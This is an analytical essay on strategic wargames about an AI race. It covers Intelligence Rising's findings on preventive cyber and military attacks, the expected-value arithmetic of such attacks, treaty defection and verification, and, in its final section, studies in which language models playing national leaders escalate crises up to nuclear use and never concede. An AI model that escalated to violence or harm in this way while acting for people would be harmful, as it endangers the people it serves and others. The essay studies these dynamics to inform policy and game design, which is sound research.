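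Preparation also requires the right players. Most of the former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers who played Societal Warfare won't be making decisions in a real crisis. The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe are better suited to preparation because senior officials played them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held another better-suited exercise in July 2026, about AI-enabled cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that members and staff of two House committees took part. Legislators wouldn't run the response, but they can draft a bill if the exercise shows that the government lacks a legal authority it needs.

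Even the right players change jobs, so a government stays prepared only if it repeats the exercise or writes down what it learned. It is hard to show that a game changed policy. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn and other prominent Washington figures played Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack in which the country ran short of vaccine. Later that year, the US government ordered enough vaccine for the whole population. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came in between and might have led to the same order without the exercise, though people often credit it.

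Governments can also ignore a game's results. In September 1964, senior American officials played Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March.

A game is more likely to influence policy if someone with authority is waiting for the results. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the US Secretary of Defense set up a board on information warfare in January 1995, and RAND provided an exercise to support its work. Organisers of an AI exercise can do something similar by agreeing before the session who will receive the list of missing plans, and by asking that person six months later which of those plans now exist.

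## What the games show about escalation

In a race game, unlike a scripted crisis exercise, a rival team can retaliate. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, one side was about to build radically transformative AI and the other attacked to stop it. A preventive attack can range from sabotage by hackers to a military strike.

### Evidence from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, in the journal *Futures*. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper.

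The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing events from the early game to the end and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how prominent they had been. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. For games with neither record, the study relies on memories that were up to four years old.

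Alexander Saeri, a co-author but not a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from his own games. Each then listed his answers to three questions, one of which asked for recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. In a joint session, they grouped the answers and named the groups. Making the lists separately kept the facilitators from influencing each other that day, but they had been exchanging experiences for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' reflections are not independent.

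This method can show that a kind of attack happens and what tends to precede it, but not how often it happens. Suppose that 6 of the 17 forms had mentioned a preventive attack. The share in all 43 games could then be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the other 26 games had one, to 74 per cent, if all of them did. The facilitators' memories narrow that range somewhat, but people remember games with a nuclear war better than games in which negotiations failed.

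The players weren't representative of governments either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups and four AI companies. At least 39 games included someone who worked, or was training to work, in AI development or governance. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China.

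### Theft, sabotage and force

Escalation usually starts with spying. Early in a game, teams use cyber power to steal or sabotage research, and governments do this more often than companies. Teams also use older methods, as in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues where the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to reveal secret research.

Later, new AI capabilities give some teams much more cyber power, and theft can then decide the race. Surprisingly often, one bloc leads in cyber power late in the game while the other leads in AI research, so the first can steal the second's work. A company and a government that pool their defences can still lose their work to theft on a dice roll. Sometimes the theft sets off further attacks or leads the blocs to negotiate. If nobody reacts, both blocs may go on to deploy.

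Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the teams that launch preventive attacks "bad losers". The attackers are usually a government and a company from the same country, acting as a bloc. For example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to the goal and launch a cyber operation to halt the work or put themselves in a position to steal it. According to Axios, the game's developers have become more concerned that governments would use military force in this way.

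In the games, China sometimes responds with military force when two American companies race each other and skimp on safety. The players who attack might fear American dominance, an AI that nobody controls, or both. The difference matters for policy because better safety measures would reassure China only about an uncontrolled AI. Asking these players for their main reason on the move sheet would help to separate the two fears.

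Military force rarely plays a major role before the end of the game. When it does, the cause is usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. Disrupting Taiwan's chip exports slows AI research without stopping it, and Taiwan doesn't generally decide the outcome. In one example from the study, a Chinese blockade disrupts these exports and slows the teams based in the United States.

The idea of fighting over Taiwan's chips may not come entirely from the players. In the Paris session that TIME describes, the facilitator linked the American chip embargo to an invasion. A Chinese team that hears this learns that the facilitator considers invasion a natural response, and will probably expect a favourable ruling if it tries one. An organiser could have the Chinese team write down its response to an embargo before the facilitator comments.

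Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up military power can be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams can hide a cyber build-up but not a military one. Many players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than using troops. Secrecy could well have the same effect outside the game, since a government can't respond to a threat it hasn't noticed. But the rules of the game determine what a team can hide. If a designer made every team's cyber score public and attacks became rarer, that would support the secrecy explanation.

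War never led to a better outcome in the games. It destroyed data centres, reduced the supply of AI researchers, wiped out safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI in a hurry. The facilitators decided on this damage, so it isn't evidence of what a real war would destroy. But the players themselves chose to fight, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

### How one war started

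The players of one online game later wrote their own accounts, which give more detail about motives than the facilitators' summaries do. The person playing China had played before and began by secretly building cyber power. China started with five points of cyber power to America's four, and a three-point lead would win the game. Meanwhile, the American team spent six simulated years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more capable AI.

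When China came close to winning through cyber power, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore the company's research into autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which put it one step from AGI. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and used cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. Alphabet lost so much talent that it could roll only one die in its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. A newly elected American president responded with nuclear weapons. The Chinese-led coalition still won, spent years checking the safety of its system and deployed it successfully.

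The players' accounts reveal several causes of China's preventive attack besides the apparent one, that it was about to lose. The American team had broken the agreement so that China couldn't meet one of the game's victory conditions. China's player had asked for the role to outmanoeuvre players who were likely to be cooperative, but had planned only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher, who was running the game, mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so a clearer explanation of the rules might have kept China from learning that there was anything to attack.

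### When an attack pays

Even so, a government that is losing the race could have a rational motive to attack. It does better to attack than to wait if

p × q × L > C

The government attacks if p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the attack works, q is the chance that the rival otherwise wins, L is the loss if the rival wins, and C is the loss from war, in the same units as L. If p is 0.5, q is 0.6, L is 100 and C is 20, then p × q × L is 30, so the government attacks.

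Comparing the expected losses gives the same answer. A government that waits has a 60 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 60. A government that attacks loses 20 to the war. The attack fails half the time, which leaves a further expected loss of 30, for a total of 50. Attacking therefore reduces the expected loss by 10, even though it makes war certain and is as likely to fail as to succeed.

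Changing one number at a time shows what would prevent the attack or make it more tempting. The values are illustrative.

| Situation | p | q | L | p × q × L | C | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Earlier in the race | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Rival certain to win | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| Better-protected data centres | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | No |
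| Coming second matters less | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 | 20 | No |
| Cyberattack with a one-in-four chance of causing war | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 5 | Yes |

The inequality fits the pattern in Intelligence Rising fairly well. Attacks come late because q rises as the rival approaches its goal. Teams use hackers before troops because an untraceable attack is less likely to cause a war. With an expected loss of 5, a cyberattack is worthwhile even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of working.

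It also depends on the strong assumption that a successful attack stops the rival for good. If success only lowers the rival's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10, which is too small to justify the attack. A government that believes it can only delay its rival therefore needs a form of attack with much smaller drawbacks, or must expect the delay to let it win the race itself.

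In practice, a government has to guess q. In the online game, everyone knew that Alphabet was one step from AGI, and the person playing China later doubted that real leaders would have such clear information. If q is 0.3 but a government believes it is 0.6, the government accepts a loss of 20 from war to avoid an expected loss of 15. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, and concludes that faster development could make the rivalry more stable.

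A shorter period of ambiguity would leave less time for wars to start by mistake, but it could make deliberate wars more likely. Once a government knows that its rival will win (q = 1), attacking is the better choice if it has more than a one-in-five chance of working. Whether a shorter period reduces the risk of war therefore depends on whether governments are more likely to attack because they have misread the race or because they have read it correctly.

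Two policy proposals try to change the inequality in opposite ways. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", an idea from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that is modelled on nuclear deterrence. States would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and the threat of sabotage should deter such bids. The threat is credible only if sabotage is likely to work, so p has to stay high.

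By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, which would lower p. They also want it to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, which would lower L by making second place less disastrous. The two proposals conflict over whether data centres should be easy to disable. Protecting them reduces the temptation to attack but also weakens the threat that is supposed to restrain whoever is ahead.

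### Breakwater and Tsunami

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND designed to study when competitors might launch preventive attacks, using cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. RAND also designed it to study how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect competitors' strategy and tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

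The question about beliefs concerns q. A designer could investigate it by telling some groups that AGI is probably two years away and others that it is probably ten, with everything else the same. If the groups with the short timeline attacked more, their beliefs would be a likely cause. RAND had begun playing Breakwater by April 2026 and describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are not yet evidence of how often governments would attack.

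Tsunami, which RAND described in October 2025, covers a longer period. It explores how national leaders make decisions while they develop AGI and bring it into their societies, amid economic, military and cultural challenges. The longer period matters to the case for an attack because L depends on what happens after the first country develops AGI. A government that expects to have its own AGI within a year has less reason to start a war than one that expects permanent subordination. If a game ends when the first system arrives, players have to imagine that difference.

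### Other explanations for the attacks

People may attack in games because they want something to happen. In Intelligence Rising, using one of a turn's two policy actions to wait feels like a waste. If that were the only reason, leading teams would attack about as often as losing teams. The facilitators remember mainly losing teams attacking, which supports the preventive motive, but they give no counts. Designers can weaken the bias toward action by letting teams save an unused action for the next turn. They can also run some sessions in which the teams stay level, to see how often players attack when nobody is about to lose.

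Players sometimes avoid escalation. On 27 April 2024, a student-led group at William & Mary, an American university, tested Ba's Maze, a game about a nuclear crisis between the United States and China. Valle, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *After-Action Report* that the American team resisted raising its military alert level until it had no other option. The Chinese team often chose conventional forces even when the adjudicators suggested a nuclear strike.

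The adjudicators made the crisis escalate anyway. They listened in on both teams and introduced events to provoke them. In the third move, they had a local Chinese commander use force against an American blockade, and the United States lost a ship. The fourth move began with a Chinese nuclear torpedo killing 5,000 American sailors. The players found this discouraging because they kept trying to calm the crisis, but each move began with a worse one. They also had no time to negotiate with the other team. Someone reading only the list of events could easily conclude that players tend to escalate, even though these players mostly tried not to.

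Ba's Maze was a single test, and it wasn't about an AI race, so neither team could win a technological prize by attacking. But it shows why the record has to separate the players' moves from the adjudicators'. A stricter rule would let adjudicators answer questions about force but not suggest using it. Under that rule, China might have kept its plan for anonymous cyberattacks in the online game of Intelligence Rising.

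A different problem arises when players know that a turn is the last one, because they don't have to worry about retaliation, sanctions or a reputation for breaking promises. Suppose 5 of the 20 points in the cost of war fall immediately and 15 fall in later turns. With p at 0.5 and L at 100, a player who counts the full cost attacks if q is above 0.4. On the last turn only the 5 points count, so the same player attacks if q is above 0.1. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when teams reach a hurried agreement near the end, defections often lead to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

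A random ending reduces this effect. If the facilitator rolls a die after each turn and stops the game only on a 1, the later costs have a five-in-six chance of counting. The expected cost is then 17.5, and the player attacks if q is above 0.35, close to the threshold when the full cost counts. Organisers can also announce six turns and stop after four, but they lose the final turns and can fool each group only once. Intelligence Rising has no fixed last turn, but players can tell from the technology tree and the clock when the end is near.

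Removing the last turn could make the game less realistic, because if the first country to build such a system gained a permanent advantage, its rivals really would have only one more chance to act. Playing two more turns after the first deployment would help to show whether players attack because of that last chance or because the session is about to end. If attacks before deployment then became much rarer, players had probably been taking advantage of the end of the session. A longer game wouldn't necessarily be more peaceful, because repeated play makes the rivalry worse in Root's model.

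Players don't suffer the consequences of a war, and this may be the hardest problem to fix. At the end of the online game, after China's attack and the American nuclear strike, the United States was close to collapse. The group didn't explore this in much detail and assumed that most of the world was unaffected. The person playing China later pointed out that an American collapse would have caused a worldwide recession. One of the American players realised during the game that a Chinese victory was better than everyone losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. People who play this way treat C as smaller than it would be and L as larger, and both errors favour an attack.

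Organisers can give players more reason to avoid war by subtracting its damage from every team's score, including the winner's, by having the attackers govern their country for another two turns, or by recruiting officials who would have to defend the decision in front of colleagues. Players still won't be responsible for real deaths, so they will probably still attack more often than real governments would. Organisers can learn more by comparing games with different penalties for war than by counting the attacks in one game. If players attack just as often when the rules double the penalty, they aren't weighing it, and their attacks are poor evidence about governments that would have to live with the damage.

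## What the games show about cooperation

Attacks become less likely if rivals can agree on how to develop AI, and players of Intelligence Rising often try to reach such an agreement. They find it much easier to cooperate with teams from their own country than with the other side.

### Companies and their governments

Players tend to form national blocs without being told to. The facilitator presents the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu as separate teams, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their players spend most turns at the same table, planning together. The American government team usually spends its early turns persuading companies to join it. The companies often want something in return, such as favourable regulation, and late in the game they are in a position to bargain because they may have as much money and AI research capacity as the government. In quite a few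 games, American companies agree to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, and many do the research in secret.

In most games, the American and Chinese governments race through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming public-private partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the governments race each other directly, which often requires nationalisation because the companies are better at research. Chinese teams often nationalise a company late in the game, while American teams tend to settle for a partnership or, in one example, a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. American teams very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets federal agencies take control of a firm's operations when national security depends on them.

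In an American partnership, the company often keeps the final decision on whether to deploy, and the government provides military protection. A government that has nationalised its company decides on both deployment and protection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider nationalisation the most effective solution to the coordination problem, especially alongside international agreements, and they advise governments to study it early so that they don't have to improvise.

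The games support this advice only weakly. In them, American companies deceive their government much more often than Chinese companies do, but that may only reflect how Western players expect Chinese companies to behave.

### Urging safety and deploying anyway

Company teams spend a fair amount of time convincing their own government and the rival one that AI safety matters, but they put most of their talent into reaching the next capability level. Near the end, they hurriedly assign people to the missing safety technologies or try to get governments to pay for the work. Even a sincere company has a reason to behave this way, because everyone benefits from published safety research but only the company that does it falls behind.

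In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of waiting. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players already knew the arguments about AI risk. Although this finding rests partly on memory, it is one of the study's more reliable ones, because the facilitators would probably have remembered even one exception.

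The reason nobody waited is harder to identify. Suppose a team's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and one more turn of research would raise that to 90 per cent. During that turn there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival deploys first, with a system that also has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The team values its own success at 1, the rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. Deploying now is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the team deploys even though it takes the danger seriously. It would wait if it valued the rival's success at 0.8, which would make waiting worth 0.82, or if the chance of being overtaken were only 10 per cent.

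Facilitators could test how much the rival affects the decision by offering the same choice to a team that is several turns ahead. In the online game in which China attacked Alphabet, the Chinese-led coalition spent years on safety checks when no rival was left to overtake it, a hint that the rival does affect the decision.

### Agreements and the defection check

Races often lead to negotiations near the end of a game, but under time pressure the two governments usually fail to agree on terms. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow development or develop the technology jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator could run an optional defection check, telling each party in secret how hard it would be to cheat under the agreed verification and asking whether it would comply.

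The game's dice can illustrate why the difficulty matters. If a cheating team rolls three dice and needs one success to escape notice, it has a 70 per cent chance. If inspectors in the data centres raise the requirement to two successes, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A team that would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught should cheat at 70 per cent but not at 26. But if cheating could win the race, and the team would gain four times as much from winning as it would lose by being caught, it should cheat whenever its chance of escaping notice is above 20 per cent, so even the inspectors wouldn't deter it.

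Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one party with significant research capacity usually defects. This can happen even when most players comply. If four parties sign a treaty and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of complying, at least one will defect 59 per cent of the time.

The check may also encourage defection, because a facilitator who asks "Will you comply or defect?" makes cheating sound like a normal move. To test this, an organiser could drop the question and see whether fewer teams cheat when they have to submit violations as secret actions. Players also rarely prioritise audits of AI companies, even though deception is common in most games. This neglect of verification is better evidence, because nobody prompts it.

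Elections put agreements at risk too. When a Republican president replaces a Democrat, the American team often drops the previous strategy, and other states can no longer rely on its commitments. The size of the change depends on how the players portray the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the real effect would be uncertain, but it may also reflect how the players, who are young, educated Europeans and North Americans, view Republicans.

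### How one agreement failed

The players' accounts of the online game show how an agreement can fail. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The Americans began with a modest proposal that everyone publish their safety research. Over several turns this grew into the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and both companies would stop most research on more capable AI. To win American support, China had to give up some cyber power to monitor Tencent. A naval clash near Taiwan halted the talks for a turn, but both sides backed down because the agreement required peace.

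The agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. It also left out every company without a player. The Americans had expected it to freeze the race, but then realised that companies such as OpenAI and Sony would carry on. Tencent and Alphabet jointly pressed these companies to stop, without success. Alphabet was therefore giving up part of its lead with no assurance that the race would end.

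An early draft of the text committed China to a no-hacking agreement and the loss of one point of cyber power. That line was missing from the amended version that China's player posted after an American player asked for one quickly. The American had to sign at once to finish that turn and didn't notice. China's player later called this a "sneaky example" and pointed out that, if the line had stayed in, other countries could have blamed China for continuing to build up its cyber forces.

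The agreement collapsed when Alphabet went beyond the cyber weapons research that the American team had promised to ignore. Alphabet's player reasoned that somebody would build transformative AI anyway, and that it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. The American team had already used both of its policy actions. One of its players had about two minutes to react and thought too late of sending troops into Alphabet.

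After China attacked, the Americans offered to submit to Chinese leadership. Gruetzemacher, the game master, gave this a low chance of succeeding under their populist president, and the dice roll failed. The Americans then defended Alphabet during its failed attempt at AGI. One American player was unnerved by how easily wanting to cooperate had turned into gambling with everyone's survival.

The participants disagreed about how realistic the game was. Gruetzemacher found it plausible that a company with better cyber capabilities than its government could hide a project from it, though he thought he should have rolled dice to decide whether it succeeded. He found it less plausible that a company would openly announce that it was violating a treaty. China's player thought Alphabet's refusal to give up its lead fitted the real company's incentives, but doubted that their own play was realistic,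 because Chinese politicians are probably more concerned with keeping their positions at home than with clever diplomacy. One American player kept switching between playing a realistic Harris administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government.

That last admission matters for the agreement as well as its collapse. An altruistic player in the role of president may be more willing than a real president to spend six years negotiating and to trust a partner who posts the final text. Some of the agreement's gaps would still matter with other players. For example, any treaty between two governments and two companies has to deal with the companies that haven't signed.

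### What came before good endings

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players have the best chance of a good ending when they recognise the problem early, build trust over several simulated years and then sign agreements with strict verification. Pausing before the last level of the technology tree, which is AGI or comprehensive AI services, also often prevented a catastrophe.

These pauses are consistent with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because players agreed to them before anybody had a finished system to give up. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is also easier while AGI seems far away. However, pausing works partly because the designers assumed that safety research improves the odds on the final roll, so extra turns help if teams use them for safety. The players themselves agreed on a pause and kept to it, which the facilitators concede may be less realistic.

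At least one team championed safety in almost every game, sometimes perhaps only to gain soft power, so the presence of such a team can't explain why some games ended well and others badly. Early success can make players complacent. After strong action on safety in the first turns, governments sometimes moved on to other goals.

The facilitators came to think that states often also need a pledge that whoever develops radically transformative AI first will respect other states' autonomy and values. Without it, a government that is behind might see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the gain from attacking was 30 and the loss from war was 20. If a pledge halves the expected loss from a rival's victory, from 100 to 50, the gain from attacking falls to 15. This is less than the loss from war, so the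 government no longer attacks.

The government has to believe the pledge, though. The table is based on the assumption that a broken pledge is worth nothing, with the attack's chance of working still at 50 per cent and the cost of war still at 20.

| Situation | Rival's chance of winning | Expected loss if the rival wins | Gain from attacking | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 60% | 100 | 30 | Yes |
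| Pledge certain to hold | 60% | 50 | 15 | No |
| Pledge has a 50% chance of holding | 60% | 75 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Pledge certain to hold, rival certain to win | 100% | 50 | 25 | Yes |

With these numbers, the government needs to think the pledge has more than a two-in-three chance of holding. Once the rival is certain to win, even a fully credible pledge fails unless it brings the expected loss below 40.

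The hard part is making a pledge credible, because a state with an overwhelming lead could break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the example of China promising to let Western states develop their own systems. To make the promise binding, engineers might have to build safeguards into China's AI, and foreign inspectors would have to check them. This would require unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive technology either side has. If China decided that the drawbacks of allowing independent Western systems were too great, Western states might have to use a Chinese system that follows Chinese principles on censorship and surveillance. China would face the same problem if the United States came first. A pledge would also have to address territorial disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, where the parties already disagree about whose autonomy counts.

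Over the years, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially with such an agreement in place. They inferred the pledge's value from watching games end in war, which is weaker evidence than comparing games with and without a pledge.

### Does a race game teach people to race?

Perhaps cooperation fails because the designers call the situation a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also explore other descriptions that could encourage collaboration. They were writing about public debate, but their concern applies at least as strongly to a game that puts people on rival teams and sets conditions for winning.

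Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as implicitly zero-sum: one team's gain tends to be another's loss. An American player in the online game complained that either one party could win or everyone could lose, and wished for a victory that all the teams could share. The rules did not reward cooperation, and this player had pursued it early on only because it seemed "cool".

A designer could answer that real officials also hear AI development called a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Removing the word "race" from a game might therefore make the players less like the officials they represent. This is a good reason to use the word if the game is meant to test how today's officials would behave,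 but not if it is meant to test whether they could behave differently.

Players also bring their own beliefs about what AGI is. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. A facilitator who supplies a definition may therefore push players towards racing, even without mentioning a race.

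The two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise described earlier partly test what happens when leaders want to cooperate. An American government that wanted a pause got one, and humans won easily, but a Chinese government with similar concerns failed. The American result shows that players can avoid racing even with rival teams and superintelligence approaching, though the Chinese result suggests that they need leverage as well as goodwill.

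But each result comes from a single game, and the organisers had decided in advance that one government would want to cooperate. The variants tested what such a government could achieve, not whether players would choose to cooperate if the designers described the situation differently.

The American variant resembles the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor describes the plan as American-Chinese cooperation on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers of the announcement argued about what would happen if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power. One suggested stationing Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another objected that both governments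 would then know the method and could secretly run such systems, so the deal would hold only if each was frightened enough to hold back on its own.

A game could model this problem by making defection easier after a breakthrough, even if the teams had invested heavily in verification. A treaty that held up in several such games would be more impressive than one that held only while cheating required a very large data centre.

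An organiser could test the framing by giving similar groups the same roles, technology and dice, but telling half the groups that they are in a race and the other half that they are managing a dangerous technology together. A separate comparison could add a shared victory for teams that keep the world stable. If the description changed how often players sign and keep agreements, the objection would be right about the language. If only the shared victory made a difference, the scoring would be the more likely cause.

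## Using language models as players

Testing whether the word "race" makes players race requires many groups of similar people, which few organisers can recruit. Language models can play the same game hundreds of times in a few hours and produce a written explanation of their moves each time. Researchers have mostly had the models play leaders in military crises, and more recently companies in the AI race.

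### How a model plays a turn

A language-model player consists of a large language model and a program that sends it text and reads a move from the reply. The text starts with a role prompt, which identifies the leader the model is playing and often gives that leader's goals. The text then describes the state of the world, such as each side's forces and the events of the last turn. The program asks for a move, either from a menu or in the model's own words. Fixed rules, a person or another model determine the results, which go into the next prompt. The model has no memory of earlier turns unless the program includes them in the prompt, so the designer chooses how much of the game's history each player can use.

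*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses a typical design, in which a single model plays six nations for 14 turns. For each nation, the model picks from 30 actions and explains its reasoning. A "world model" then summarises all the nations' actions in the prompt that opens the next turn. The nations have invented identities so a model can't simply copy what it has read about a real country. Each of the three models tested played 30 games, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

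Giving players a menu of moves makes their choices easy to count, but it also shows them which moves the designer has in mind. If players describe moves in their own words, someone has to decide afterwards whether "a limited demonstration at sea" counts as an attack.

When a language model is told to play a country, the results describe the model's portrayal of that country rather than the country itself. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, warns that a phrase such as "Russia as a spoiler" is only shorthand for what a model did when told to play Russia. The model reproduces patterns in its training text about how Russia is expected to behave. Games with human players have much the same problem when Westerners play China.

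### Early comparisons with people

An influential early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five off-the-shelf models. They played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that arms races developed even from the neutral start. Because only models played, the experiment couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

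In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and language models the same crisis scenario. The second version of the paper covers 107 national security experts in 21 teams, who advised the US president on a confrontation near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams chose a response to Chinese militia boats around an American carrier group and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had malfunctioned and killed some of the militia, whatever the team had decided. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated 80 games with teams of six.

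For 13 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, however, a fairly large difference could go undetected. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

The models sometimes reacted strangely to instructions. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at the Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

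When a model had to write the team's discussion before choosing, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they insisted on discussion in the prompt. A model would therefore be a poor replacement for the players in RAND's crisis exercises, where disagreements are much of what the organisers want to record.

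By contrast, GPT-4 was more defensive than the human players in a December 2023 game at George Mason University, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024). A human council and a council played by GPT-4 each advised on a Taiwan crisis, while a human team played China against both. The human council threatened force, launched cyberattacks and sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan.

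This was a single game, and Americans played China. They also overheard some of the human council's meetings, so they may have known more about how far its members would go. Still, the game shows that a cautious player can end up in a war if its opponent mistakes caution for weakness, so an organiser shouldn't judge a model's restraint only by the model's own moves.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

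In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously. The menu described 30 options in words, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, but didn't show the number that the program used to rank each one. Old events faded from a player's memory, except for major betrayals. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side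 that took the action knew when this had happened by accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The one game without tactical use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 to that level.

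The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it appears to count every action at 450 or above on the hidden scale. Tactical use is at 450, but a threat of strategic attack is at 850. If so, a game in which a side made that threat without using any nuclear weapons would count as nuclear use.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its median peak was 175, a form of nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against another model. Like the council played by GPT-4, it invited aggression by being reliably restrained. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won 75 per cent of its games. This jump resembles the last-turn problem in games between people. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story.

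No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules may explain much of it. After each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who conceded therefore usually lost territory. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but no victory condition depended on how many people died. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. Claude, playing an aggressor, cited the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" as its reason to press its advantage.

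Payne answers the charge that the setting primed the models by pointing out that each of them played both sides and still had its own style. Claude, for example, escalated steadily but never chose all-out war, while Gemini was erratic. This is good evidence that the differences come from the models themselves, but the behavior they shared could still come from the rules, which were the same for all of them. Payne compares the rate of nuclear use with history, in which no crisis between great powers has led to it, rather than with the rate among people playing the same game.

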